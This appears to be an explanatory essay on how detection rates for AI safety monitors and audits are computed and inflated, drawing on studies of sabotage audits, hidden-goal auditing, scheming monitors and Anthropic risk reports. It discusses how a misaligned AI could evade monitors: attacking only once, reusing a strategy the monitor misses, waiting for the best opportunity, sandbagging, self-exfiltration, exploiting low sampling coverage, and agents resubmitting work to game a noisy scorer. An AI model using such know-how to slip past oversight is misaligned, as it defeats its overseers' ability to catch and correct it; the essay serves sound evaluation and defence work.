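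In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, and succeeded all three times on 31%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 54% would imply a chance of about 23% per attempt, and the model would have succeeded all three times on only about 1% of tasks. On most tasks, the model instead succeeded either every time or never.

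A monitor that behaves this way gains little from reruns, and the few verdicts that do change will include harmless cases. Suppose that, out of 100 misbehaving transcripts, a monitor flags 70 on every run, 20 on no run and the other 10 on half of its runs. A single run catches 75. Out of 100 harmless transcripts, it never flags 90 and flags the other 10 on a fifth of its runs, for 2 false alarms per run. If a flag on any of ten runs counts, the monitor catches 80 and raises about 9 false alarms. (These numbers are invented.)

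Programmers can count any success because the unit tests reject the failures. Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. When they instead chose among 100 attempts using only the model's confidence in its output, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems, 7 points more than with a single attempt. Using the tests to choose gave a 40-point gain. Monitors have no equivalent of a unit test for misbehavior, so someone has to examine each flag to find out whether it is right.

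The measure a team reports can also change how it sets up its system. Chen and colleagues found that more randomness in the output helped when success on any one of many attempts counted, because the attempts varied more. For one of their smaller models, the best randomness setting for 100 attempts was four times as high as the best setting for one. Similarly, a team that tunes a monitor for the any-run rate may end up with one that does worse on a single run.

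Readers often can't tell how many runs a reported rate is based on. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers give only the single-attempt success rate, often from one run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

### Reporting the best prompt

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts for its monitor, and all of them are equally good, with a true detection rate of 80%. It tests each on 100 misbehaving cases. By chance, some prompts will catch 76 and others 85. The standard deviation of a measured rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt is therefore expected to score about 80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5%. (The bell curve is an approximation. An exact calculation gives 87.2%.)

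The team would then report a rate more than seven points too high, without doing anything that looks like cheating. The usual error bars wouldn't reveal the problem, because the standard 95% interval around 87.5% with 100 cases runs from about 81% to 94%, which leaves out the true rate. That interval is meant for a prompt chosen before the test.

The inflation grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of cases. The table uses the same approximation to show the best prompt's expected score if every prompt has a true rate of 80%.

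| Prompts tried | 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.7% | 82.3% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 83.2% |

These figures assume that the prompts' scores are independent, as they would be if each prompt had its own 100 cases. In practice, teams usually test every prompt on the same cases, so an easy batch raises all the scores together. The scores then differ less from one another, and picking the best one raises the rate less. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the best of 20 would be expected to score about 85.3% on 100 cases. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results also raises the rate, though usually by less, because neighboring thresholds flag mostly the same cases.

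A held-out test set removes this bias. The team chooses its prompt on one set of cases, then measures the winner once on a second set that played no part in the choice. The luck that helped the prompt win doesn't carry over to the second set, so its expected score there is its true rate, which is 80% in the example. This also holds if the prompts differ in quality, in which case the winner will probably be better than average. Trying 20 prompts is fine as long as the team doesn't report the winning score from the first set as if it came from a fresh test.

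The second set has to stay unused until the end. If the team dislikes the result, edits the prompt and tests again on the same cases, it is now using those cases to choose the prompt. The team also needs the false positive rate, since a prompt that was chosen because it flags almost everything will score well on the second set too.

In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want, and used separate data to select and test them. They chose the monitors' prompts using 2,000 artificial transcripts written or simulated by language models, then tested them on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. They also decided how many artificial transcripts to generate without looking at the test set.

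The chosen monitors picked up signs of scheming in the test set, but a simple search over prompts worked as well there as much heavier automatic optimization. Further optimization brought no more improvement and led to overfitting, where the prompts became suited to the particular transcripts used to choose them. The test transcripts were also more realistic, so a drop in performance between the two sets would reflect both the change of setting and luck in choosing the prompts that didn't carry over. An estimate of how a monitor will perform in real use should account for both.

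AI systems that do research can exploit this kind of luck too. Anthropic (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce misbehavior in other models, and an automatic scorer graded each method. Anthropic detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded those records. One of the main kinds of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that noise in the scorer would raise its score.

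### Audits of AI safety research

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both single and pooled audits, so it shows how much pooling raises the detection rate. One researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that aimed for a wrong conclusion. This gave 22 traces, each containing a research project's full record, including its code, results, logs and final report. The sabotaged traces contained 33 planted flaws, of which the study classed 17 as major, because the main conclusion depended on them, and 16 as minor.

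Twenty-five people with varying experience carried out 104 audits, three to six per trace. They knew that about half of the traces were sabotaged. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit and could use AI assistants, read two audits already written by the model Claude Opus 4.8, and run their own experiments. They then gave a probability that the trace was sabotaged and up to five guesses about what was wrong with it.

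The auditors' probabilities barely separated sabotaged from honest research. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which includes chance (0.5). If a probability of at least 50% counts as a flag, the auditors flagged sabotage in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged traces (55%) and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones (35%).

Pooling verdicts could turn this result into an impressive detection rate. If four people audited each trace, one flag was enough, and their verdicts were independent, they would flag 96% of sabotaged traces, but also 82% of honest ones. The study does not claim these rates, and real verdicts on the same trace would probably be correlated.

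Finding the flaws was a separate task, and auditors usually failed at it. The 55 audits of sabotaged traces gave them 155 chances to find a planted flaw. They fully identified it in 27 cases (17%), describing it well enough that the proposed fix would solve it. They partly identified it in 14 cases and missed it in 114.

At least one auditor fully identified 14 of the 33 flaws, or 42%. The 17% and the 42% come from the same audits and use the same standard of success, but the 17% is one auditor's chance of finding a flaw, while the 42% counts a flaw if anyone in the group found it. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and the auditors had worked independently, the group would have found nearly 60%. It found fewer because the flaws differed greatly in difficulty. Sixteen were not even partly identified by any auditor, while two were fully identified by a majority.

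Shenoy and colleagues also calculated an average score that gives half credit for partial identification. To pool several reports, they took the best grade any report earned for each flaw. They tested nine AI models as auditors, and the table includes the three with the highest scores.

| Auditor | One report | Two reports pooled | Three to six reports pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 21.9% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
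| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.1% | 45.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 42.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 40.9% | – |

Fable scores higher than the humans when each has one report, or when each has two. Comparing the pooled human score of 47.0% with Fable's single score of 37.1% would instead suggest that people are better at finding flaws. The AI models worked without running experiments, which the humans could do. According to the study, the models' lead is likely but not certain, because the 95% intervals for their differences from the humans narrowly include zero. Fable and Astra also had higher AUROCs than the humans, at 0.73 and 0.74, but those differences are less certain.

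Choosing among prompts could have raised the models' scores. The researchers developed the AI auditing prompts by trying many of them on finished traces from the first four experiments, which also count toward the results. They therefore repeated the comparison without those four. Fable's average score on major flaws rose from 44.1% to 54.2%, while the human average fell from 25.2% to 24.2%. Fable's lead doesn't seem to come from fitting the prompts to the test cases, although removing the four experiments also changed the mix of flaws and left only six experiments.

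Pooling helped even when total human time stayed the same. Auditors wrote interim reports after 30 and 60 minutes. Two 30-minute reports by different people together scored 31.6% on major flaws, compared with 18.4% for a single 60-minute report. Three 30-minute reports scored 39.0%, compared with 25.2% for one 90-minute report. Several people looking briefly seem to examine more between them than one person looking for longer. The comparison doesn't count AI use or time spent writing reports. Everyone also knew they had 90 minutes, so people assigned only 30 might have worked differently.

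Taking the better of two reports raises the detection rate even when the same auditor wrote both. In 11 of the 155 cases, an auditor who had at least partly identified a flaw after 30 minutes no longer did so in the final report, though some of this may be inconsistent grading. Auditors identified the flaw in 41 cases (26%) if only the final report counts, and in 52 (34%) if either report does.

Adding more reports eventually stops helping. Each sabotaged trace had human audits and 18 AI reports, two from each of the nine models. Together, these did not fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws, including five major ones that none of them identified even partly.

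Shenoy and colleagues caution that their pooled scores assume someone can select the correct diagnoses from the reports. They compared each guess with a list of the planted flaws, which nobody would have in real use. The pooled score rises with each correct guess, with no penalty for wrong ones. Of the guesses on sabotaged traces for which human auditors recorded their confidence, 64 matched a planted flaw and 195 did not. Median confidence was 30% for the correct guesses and 20% for the others, so it gave little help in telling them apart. Pooling all the human audits of a sabotaged trace produces about 22 guesses, some of them repeats. Roughly 16 of these don't match any planted flaw, though a few might still point to real, accidental errors.

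### One investigation or many

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports tests of AI agents, both singly and pooled, on a model trained to have a hidden goal and keep it secret. A single agent with tools for questioning the model, searching its training data and examining its internal workings found the goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often stuck with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another layer of the system combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

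Anthropic's social media announcement gave only the higher figure, stating that "our agent wins 42% of the time". The longer summary gives both figures and explains the difference. A reader of the announcement could easily think that a single investigation has a 42% chance of success, about three times the real figure.

The 42% rate is in one respect more realistic than the pooled scores in the research audits, because the system combined the findings itself, without a list of correct answers. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. If Anthropic ran many more than four investigations, either the investigators tended to fail together or the combining step lost some correct findings.

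Both percentages come from repeated attempts on one model with one hidden goal, so they estimate how often an investigation would solve this case. A model with a different goal might be much easier or harder to investigate. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, and warns that the results may not be representative despite its measures against overfitting. It has since built a broader test called AuditBench, which uses 56 language models that Anthropic gave hidden behaviors.

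A second agent in the 2025 study held hundreds of parallel conversations with each test model, looking for anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so the 70% rate is for the agent and the reviewer together.

### When a pooled rate is a fair description

A pooled rate fairly describes a monitoring system if the developer will do all the runs in real use and check every finding. If a developer runs its monitor five times on each transcript during testing but once after release, the single-run rate applies. The five-run rate is correct if the developer will still run the monitor five times after release, as long as the false positive rate also comes from five runs.

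In one test, Anthropic gave 45 AI agents the same instructions to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. Because a finding counted only after passing this check, it makes sense to count a flaw if any of the 45 agents found it. The result still depends on the quality of the check, but software flaws are easier to verify than an AI's intentions because a tester can often demonstrate a flaw.

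Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a human working with an automated auditing agent. The pair examined three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, though not to hide it, and two harmless models. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Five models are too few for a precise rate, but the test measured the combined system as a whole, including whether it raised false alarms.

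The research audits would meet the same standard only with considerable work. A laboratory would need three to six audits of every project, or 4.5 to 9 hours of active work, to reach the pooled human score of 47.0%. It would then have to test the roughly 20 guesses they produce, perhaps by rerunning parts of the experiment. Even reaching the 17% for single audits would require some of this testing, because an auditor received credit if any of five guesses was right.

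## Should the rate count actions, attempts, transcripts or deployments?

A long session gives a monitor many chances to catch an AI, so the any-alarm rule can raise the detection rate even when a developer has only one monitor and runs it once. How much the rate rises depends on what the developer counts as one case. This could be an action, such as a command or a file change; an attempt at a forbidden goal, which can take several actions; a whole transcript; or a deployment, meaning all the work an AI system does between release and withdrawal.

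Suppose a monitor flags 30% of harmful actions. Each sabotage attempt takes three such actions, each misbehaving transcript contains two attempts, and the deployment includes five misbehaving transcripts. If the flags are independent and one flag counts as detection, the monitor's detection rate is 30% per action, about 66% per attempt, about 88% per transcript, and over 99.99% per deployment.

| Unit of counting | Harmful actions per unit | Detection rate |
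|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 30% |
| Attempt | 3 | 66% |
| Transcript | 6 | 88% |
| Deployment | 30 | 99.998% |

A developer could truthfully publish any of these rates. Someone who wants to know whether the company would notice a misbehaving AI at all needs the per-deployment rate, but that rate doesn't measure how much sabotage would get past the monitors before they caught the AI.

### Catching one attempt or missing one

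Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attempts and an AI makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that the monitor misses all 20 is 0.1²⁰, so it is almost certain to catch the AI at least once. But the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so there is an 88% chance that it misses at least one.

| Attempts | Monitor catches at least one | Monitor misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
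| 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

The chance of catching at least one attempt matters if people can undo the harm and a single catch ends the deployment. For example, an AI might plant flaws in a company's code, and engineers might respond to the first catch by withdrawing the AI, then searching its earlier work and repairing any flaws they find. The chance of missing at least one attempt matters if a single successful attempt does irreversible harm, as when an AI deletes the only copy of some data or copies itself to a computer outside the company's control.

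A monitor that catches only 14% of attempts on average has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20, but it would need to catch 99.7% to have the same chance of catching all 20.

The AI's chance of success also depends on how quickly the developer responds. If the monitor checks each action before it runs, and the developer shuts the AI down at the first catch, the AI can succeed only if its first attempt goes undetected. The chance of that is 10%, no matter how many attempts it would have made. The chance that at least one attempt goes undetected is 88% if the AI can make all 20 before anyone responds, which can easily happen when monitors check transcripts afterward.

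Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) makes a similar distinction for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used internally and released to a small group of customers. The update calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for actions that can't be undone, so for those the company has to rely on security measures and monitors that can block an action. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats.

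### Attempts that share a blind spot

These calculations assume that each attempt is caught or missed independently of the others. Suppose instead that there are five equally common kinds of attempt, and a monitor catches 95% of four kinds and none of the fifth. Its average detection rate is 76%. If ten attempts were independent at that rate, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.24¹⁰, or more than 99.9999%.

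Now suppose the AI picks one kind at random and keeps to it. Four times out of five, the monitor can detect that kind and will almost certainly catch it at least once in ten attempts. Otherwise the AI has picked the blind spot and is never caught. The chance of at least one catch is therefore about 80%, and further attempts can't raise it. If the AI chose a new kind at random each time, the attempts would be independent and the higher figure would be right. If it knew about the blind spot and chose it deliberately, the chance would be zero. The monitor's average detection rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

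A shared blind spot lowers the chance that at least one attempt gets through. If each of ten attempts independently had a 76% chance of being caught, that chance would be 94%. For the AI that keeps to one kind of attempt, it is 52%, because the misses are concentrated in fewer deployments. The lower figure is only slightly reassuring, since all ten attempts succeed in the deployments with the blind spot.

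In a real example from Anthropic's tests, a METR staff member tried to get attacks past another of the company's monitors, which reads the user's prompts as well as the model's outputs. Anthropic scored the results by attack strategy. Five of ten strategies largely failed against an early version of the monitor, and the score rose to 7.5 out of ten against a later one. But both versions flagged about 0% of the attacks that used the best strategy. An AI that found this strategy could repeat it many times with little risk.

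Finding and using the best strategy against the monitor may be hard. The monitor scored 14 out of 15 against attacks written by AI models that had been given varying amounts of detail about that strategy. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection depends significantly on the AI not knowing the weaknesses.

### False alarms over a long transcript

Counting by transcript also raises the false positive rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and a transcript has 500 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. To limit false alarms to 5% of harmless transcripts, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 10,000.

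In practice, false alarms probably cluster. An agent hired to test a company's defenses may set off dozens in one session, while a bookkeeping agent sets off none. If 0.1% of harmless steps trigger an alarm, the share of harmless 500-step transcripts with at least one alarm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, depending on how the alarms are spread across transcripts. A developer has to measure this share on complete transcripts, because the rate per step doesn't determine it.

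Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, derive a limit on how much detection such a rule can add. They study attacks in which several agents each contribute a harmless-looking fragment of a harmful program. A monitor that checks one fragment at a time has little evidence to work with. Hu and Wang measure this evidence by the total variation distance between attack fragments and ordinary ones, which is the largest gap that any rule could achieve between its detection rate and its false positive rate on that fragment. If αᵢ is the false positive rate at step i and TVᵢ is the distance there, then for a transcript of K steps:

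false positive rate per transcript ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K

detection rate per transcript ≤ (α₁ + … + α_K) + (TV₁ + … + TV_K)

The proof adds up the chances of an alarm at each step. During an attack, each chance is at most the false positive rate at that step plus the distance, and the chance of at least one alarm is at most their sum. Suppose there are 20 steps, each with a false positive rate of 1% and a distance of 0.1 percentage points. The monitor can detect at most 22% of attacks, and if its false alarms are independent, it will also flag 18% of harmless transcripts, so nearly all of its apparent skill comes from raising many alarms. Hu and Wang give a more extreme case, in which a monitor with a false positive rate of 1/K at each of K steps flags about 63% of harmless transcripts when K is large.

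The limit isn't useful when each step contains clear evidence or when the transcript is very long, because the sum soon exceeds 100%. It also doesn't apply to monitors that read all the fragments together, because the assembled program may be easy to recognize even though no single fragment is.

Requiring several weak signals before flagging a transcript can reduce false alarms, but a rule that works on one set of transcripts may fail on another. The AI auditor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, from October 2026, counts three "suspicious" labels as a flag. The table shows what this part of its rule added for the auditor's cheaper version.

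| Sessions | Unsafe / safe sessions | Extra catches | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 81 / 68 | 8 | 1 |
| Validation set | 41 / 33 | 2 | 5 |

On the test set, counting suspicious labels added about 10 points of detection and 1.5 points of false positives. On the validation set, it added 5 points of detection and 15 points of false positives, because some harmless sessions there kept producing suspicious labels. These are small numbers, but the trade-off reversed between the two sets, and a team that had seen only the test set would have overestimated how well the rule works.

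Session length could make the rule unreliable in the same way. The full auditor examined about eight actions per session. If it labeled a hypothetical 2% of harmless actions suspicious, each independently, then 0.04% of harmless sessions with eight actions would get at least three labels, compared with 32% of those with 100 actions. A rule that requires a fixed number of labels therefore has to be adjusted for session length.

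The study contains another example of a rare event that becomes common in larger units. The company that provides the auditing model has a safety filter, which refused 16 of the full auditor's 1,215 requests, or 1.3%. The researchers treated a refusal as a flag. The refusals occurred in 14 of the 81 unsafe sessions, or 17%, and in two of the 68 safe ones. Without them, the full auditor's detection rate of 81.5% could have been as low as 64.2%. (The exact figure is unknown because auditing stopped after a refusal.)

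### Anthropic's completion-only monitor

One monitor in Anthropic's April report reads the model's completions one at a time, without the conversation that led to each. A completion is a single output, which here includes the written reasoning. The published results use different units and data.

| Test data | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial completions with misaligned reasoning | Completion | 72% |
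| Conversations from SHADE-Arena, selected for stealth | Conversation | 96% |
| SHADE-Arena conversations with direct discussion of the secret goal removed | Conversation | 97% |
| Models trained to be misaligned | Conversation | 3 of 3 |
| Anthropic's monitored internal traffic | Not stated | 1.2% |

SHADE-Arena is a test in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. Counting by conversation could alone account for roughly the difference between 72% and 96%. If a monitor had a 72% chance of catching the agent each time, it would catch it in 92% of conversations that gave it two independent chances, and in 98% of those that gave it three.

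But the datasets differ too much for us to attribute the gap to the unit. For the artificial completions, Anthropic prompted a model without the usual refusals to play a misaligned AI doing high-stakes work, such as coding or alignment research. In some, the model considers a harmful action and then rejects it. The monitor sometimes did not flag these, although Anthropic would have liked it to catch the clearer ones. The 72% may therefore partly reflect a broader definition of misbehavior. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to calculate both the share of harmful completions flagged and the share of conversations with at least one flag for the same set of conversations.

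The result of 3 out of 3 is encouraging but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 100%. The models were the three saboteurs from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which were not trained to hide. Anthropic reports that the monitor nearly always flagged several completions from such models, so the verdict on them didn't depend on a single chance flag.

The meaning of the 1.2% flag rate for internal traffic also depends on the unit. If it is the share of completions flagged, and flags are independent, a harmless session with 50 completions would have a 45% chance of at least one flag. If it is the share of conversations flagged, the monitor is far more selective. Later filters remove most flags before a person sees them, but a fair comparison with the 96% would need the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags.

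### Would an AI that attacks once attack again?

Anthropic's argument that monitoring would reveal a misaligned model relies on the chance of catching at least one attempt. In the April report, its best guess is that the monitors catch a high share of individual transcripts for most risks from a coding agent, and that Mythos Preview could not reliably exploit the monitors' weaknesses. It also says a model that attacked at all would probably attack several times. Anthropic concludes that monitoring would probably produce evidence of any egregious misbehavior in time to recover from it.

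The claim about repeated attacks rests on a calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A model that wanted to attack exactly once would do best with p = 1/n, which makes the formula (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. With three opportunities, the chance is 44%, and as the number of opportunities grows it falls toward 1/e, or 37%. Even with the ideal p, then, the model has a 56% chance of attacking either never or at least twice with three opportunities, and about 63% with many. (Anthropic's footnote prints the formula for exactly one attack next to these percentages, but the percentages are right.)

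The 63% is calculated over all models, including those that never attack, so it doesn't show that a model that attacks will probably attack again. With many opportunities and p = 1/n, a model has a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once and a 26% chance of attacking at least twice. Among the models that attack, 58% therefore attack exactly once. At this attack rate, Anthropic's claim is wrong under its own assumptions.

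The claim becomes true at higher attack rates. The table assumes many independent opportunities, and its last column also assumes that the monitor catches half of all attacks.

| Average number of attacks | Never attacks | Attacks once | Attacks at least twice | If it attacks, chance that it attacks again | If it attacks, chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% | 51% |
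| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% | 62% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

A model that attacks once is more likely than not to attack again if the average number of attacks is above about 1.26. A heavily used model could easily exceed that. With 10,000 good opportunities, a model that attacked at one in every 1,000 would make about ten attacks. To attack only once, it would need a much lower rate, and the right rate depends on the number of opportunities, which it probably doesn't know. This seems to be the best reason to believe the claim, but it depends on the model having many good opportunities.

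Anthropic also tested whether models can take a specific harmless action with a given small probability. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, could do this when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness and when Anthropic supplied a method for using it. Mythos Preview did worse when the prompt contained a random identifier, taking the action too rarely. In more realistic settings without such help, all the models stopped taking the action.

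Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to tune its attack rate well, which makes it less likely to attack exactly once. That seems right, but the models in this test erred by never acting, which suggests that a model trying to attack rarely might not attack at all. The result gives little reason to expect several attacks.

The calculation also assumes that the model decides independently at each opportunity. A model that could recognize the best moment might wait for it and attack once. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt secret tasks only if it was confident of escaping notice, the most effective prompt led it to attempt only one SHADE-Arena task, where it succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. On another test, the same prompt made the model attempt fewer tasks and succeed less often at those it attempted. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model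 can't reliably pick good opportunities, but notes that neither test closely matches the attacks it worries about.

Anthropic makes several exceptions to its argument. One is an attack that prevents later ones, for instance by changing the model's weights or prompts so that the model stops attacking. Another is strategic sandbagging, which can pass for honest failure no matter how often the model does it. Anthropic also excludes actions that can't be undone. Finally, if someone had poisoned the training data with detailed instructions, copies of the model might know the monitors' weaknesses and coordinate their attacks, though Anthropic considers that very unlikely.

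Ten attacks also produce no evidence if they all use a strategy the monitors can't detect. Anthropic's argument therefore depends as much on its assumption that the model won't reliably exploit the monitors' weaknesses as on repeated attacks.

The August report keeps the argument for reversible threats other than widespread sandbagging. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, sets it out in four steps. A model that attacks will probably attack several times, many of those attacks will happen where they are monitored, the company will probably detect at least one, and it will then probably limit the harm. The argument needs all four steps to hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be a 66% chance that all four hold.

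### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in tests

To estimate how many attempts a monitor will face, a developer needs to know how often the AI misbehaves in real use. Tests are often too small to show this. If 1,000 test queries produce no misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which would mean 3,000 cases in a million queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behavior, instead of recording only whether the query produced it. A query that gets a safe answer may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful one, which a yes-or-no record would miss. With these probabilities in place of the detection rates, the formula for pooling independent monitors gives the chance of at least one harmful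 answer. Over many queries, tiny probabilities can add up to a large risk.

The riskiest queries often account for much of that risk, but a small test will probably miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They turn each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the highest probability among 100,000 queries, they use the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, then convert that score back into a probability.

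To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the top 1% of test queries have a probability of at least 1 in 10⁴, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 10³. Making the group ten times as selective reduces the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the scores follow a straight line, each further factor of ten reduces the exponent by a quarter of its current value, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 180 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 49 for the riskiest of 100,000.

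The main experiments tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for up to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

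The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. They did better at predicting how often the probability of a key word would exceed a set threshold, even when that happened in none of the test queries. For these predictions, the average error was a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was typically wrong by a factor of at least 2,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also covers behavior closer to what AI monitors look for. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model a role) and asked models multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying themselves elsewhere. Using only tests in which no prompt had made the model favor the harmful answer, they forecast how often prompts would do so in a larger set. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, compared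 with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The researchers point out that a quiz answer may be weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, so it can't predict what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt. The experiments also extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the test size, while real use can involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts during deployment with data from real use, which would make them less sensitive to such changes.

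In April 2026, Anthropic reported that in real use, Mythos Preview was dishonest about overstepping its limits, or tried to make the overstepping harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions. That is fewer than two in a million, so a test of 1,000 similar completions would have at most a 0.2% chance of including one. The rate comes from Anthropic's own monitoring, so it leaves out any cases the monitors missed.

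## How much detection is left by the time a human sees the alert?

Misbehavior can escape notice even when the monitor works well. The monitor may never read the session. If it does and raises an alert, a filter may drop the alert before anyone sees it, or the person who sees it may decide that nothing is wrong. A detection rate from a test set usually measures only how often the monitor flags misbehavior in the sessions it reads.

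The end-to-end detection rate is the share of all misbehavior that a person finally sees and recognizes. It is the product of four shares:

end-to-end detection rate = coverage × first-stage detection × second-stage survival × recognition

Coverage is the share of an AI's activity that a monitor examines. First-stage detection is the share of misbehavior in that activity that the monitor flags. The second stage is a filter, usually another AI model, that decides which alerts reach a person. Its survival rate is the share of correctly flagged cases that it passes on. Recognition is the share of those cases that a reviewer identifies as misbehavior. Each share after the first counts only the cases that got through the previous step.

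In this invented example, an AI misbehaves 1,000 times:

| Step | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the case | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 810 |
| The second stage passes it on | 80% | 648 |
| The reviewer recognizes it | 80% | 518 |

The developer could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, but people would recognize only 52% of the misbehavior. A perfect monitor would raise that to just 58%, because cases would still be lost at the other three steps. The end-to-end rate cannot exceed the lowest of the four shares.

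Multiplying rates from separate tests can give the wrong overall detection rate. Suppose half of all misbehavior is blatant and half is subtle, and the monitor and the second stage each flag 90% of the blatant cases and 50% of the subtle ones they see. Each then has an average rate of 70%, and multiplying the averages predicts that 49% of cases will get through both stages to a human. The actual figure is 53%, because most of the cases the monitor flags are blatant, so the second stage does better on them than its average suggests. Shared blind spots therefore make a chain of filters detect more than the product of its rates, since a case lost at the first stage can't be lost again at the second, even though they make a pool of monitors detect less than the formula for independent monitors predicts.

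Coverage can cause a much larger error in the other direction. In the formula, coverage is the share of misbehavior that the monitor examines, but developers usually measure the share of traffic it examines. The two are equal only if misbehavior is as common in monitored traffic as elsewhere. If a monitor examines 90% of traffic but half of the misbehavior happens in the other 10%, the first share in the table falls from 90% to 50%, and the end-to-end rate falls from 52% to 29%.

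### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview gives enough detail to follow an alert through most of these steps. Anthropic's pipeline works offline, meaning it checks agents' actions inside the company after they happen. At the time, two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6, covered most internal users. One, the completion-only monitor, reads single outputs. The other also reads the prompt, which for an agent normally includes the session so far.

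Anthropic doesn't send everything to both monitors. The share it samples depends on the kind of traffic and especially on the scaffold, the software that lets a model work as an agent.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with written reasoning from the most common scaffolds | Completion-only | 100% |
| Other completions with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion-only | 5% |
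| Exchanges from the most common scaffolds in which the agent takes an action | Prompt-and-completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt-and-completion | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt-and-completion | 0.02% |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt-and-completion | 100% |

A 25% sample reaches more than 25% of transcripts, because most transcripts contain many actions. Anthropic says the second monitor therefore covers most prompts from the most common scaffolds. The next table gives the chance that a monitor reads at least one exchange in a session, assuming Anthropic samples each exchange independently.

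| Share sampled | Session of 10 exchanges | 100 exchanges | 500 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

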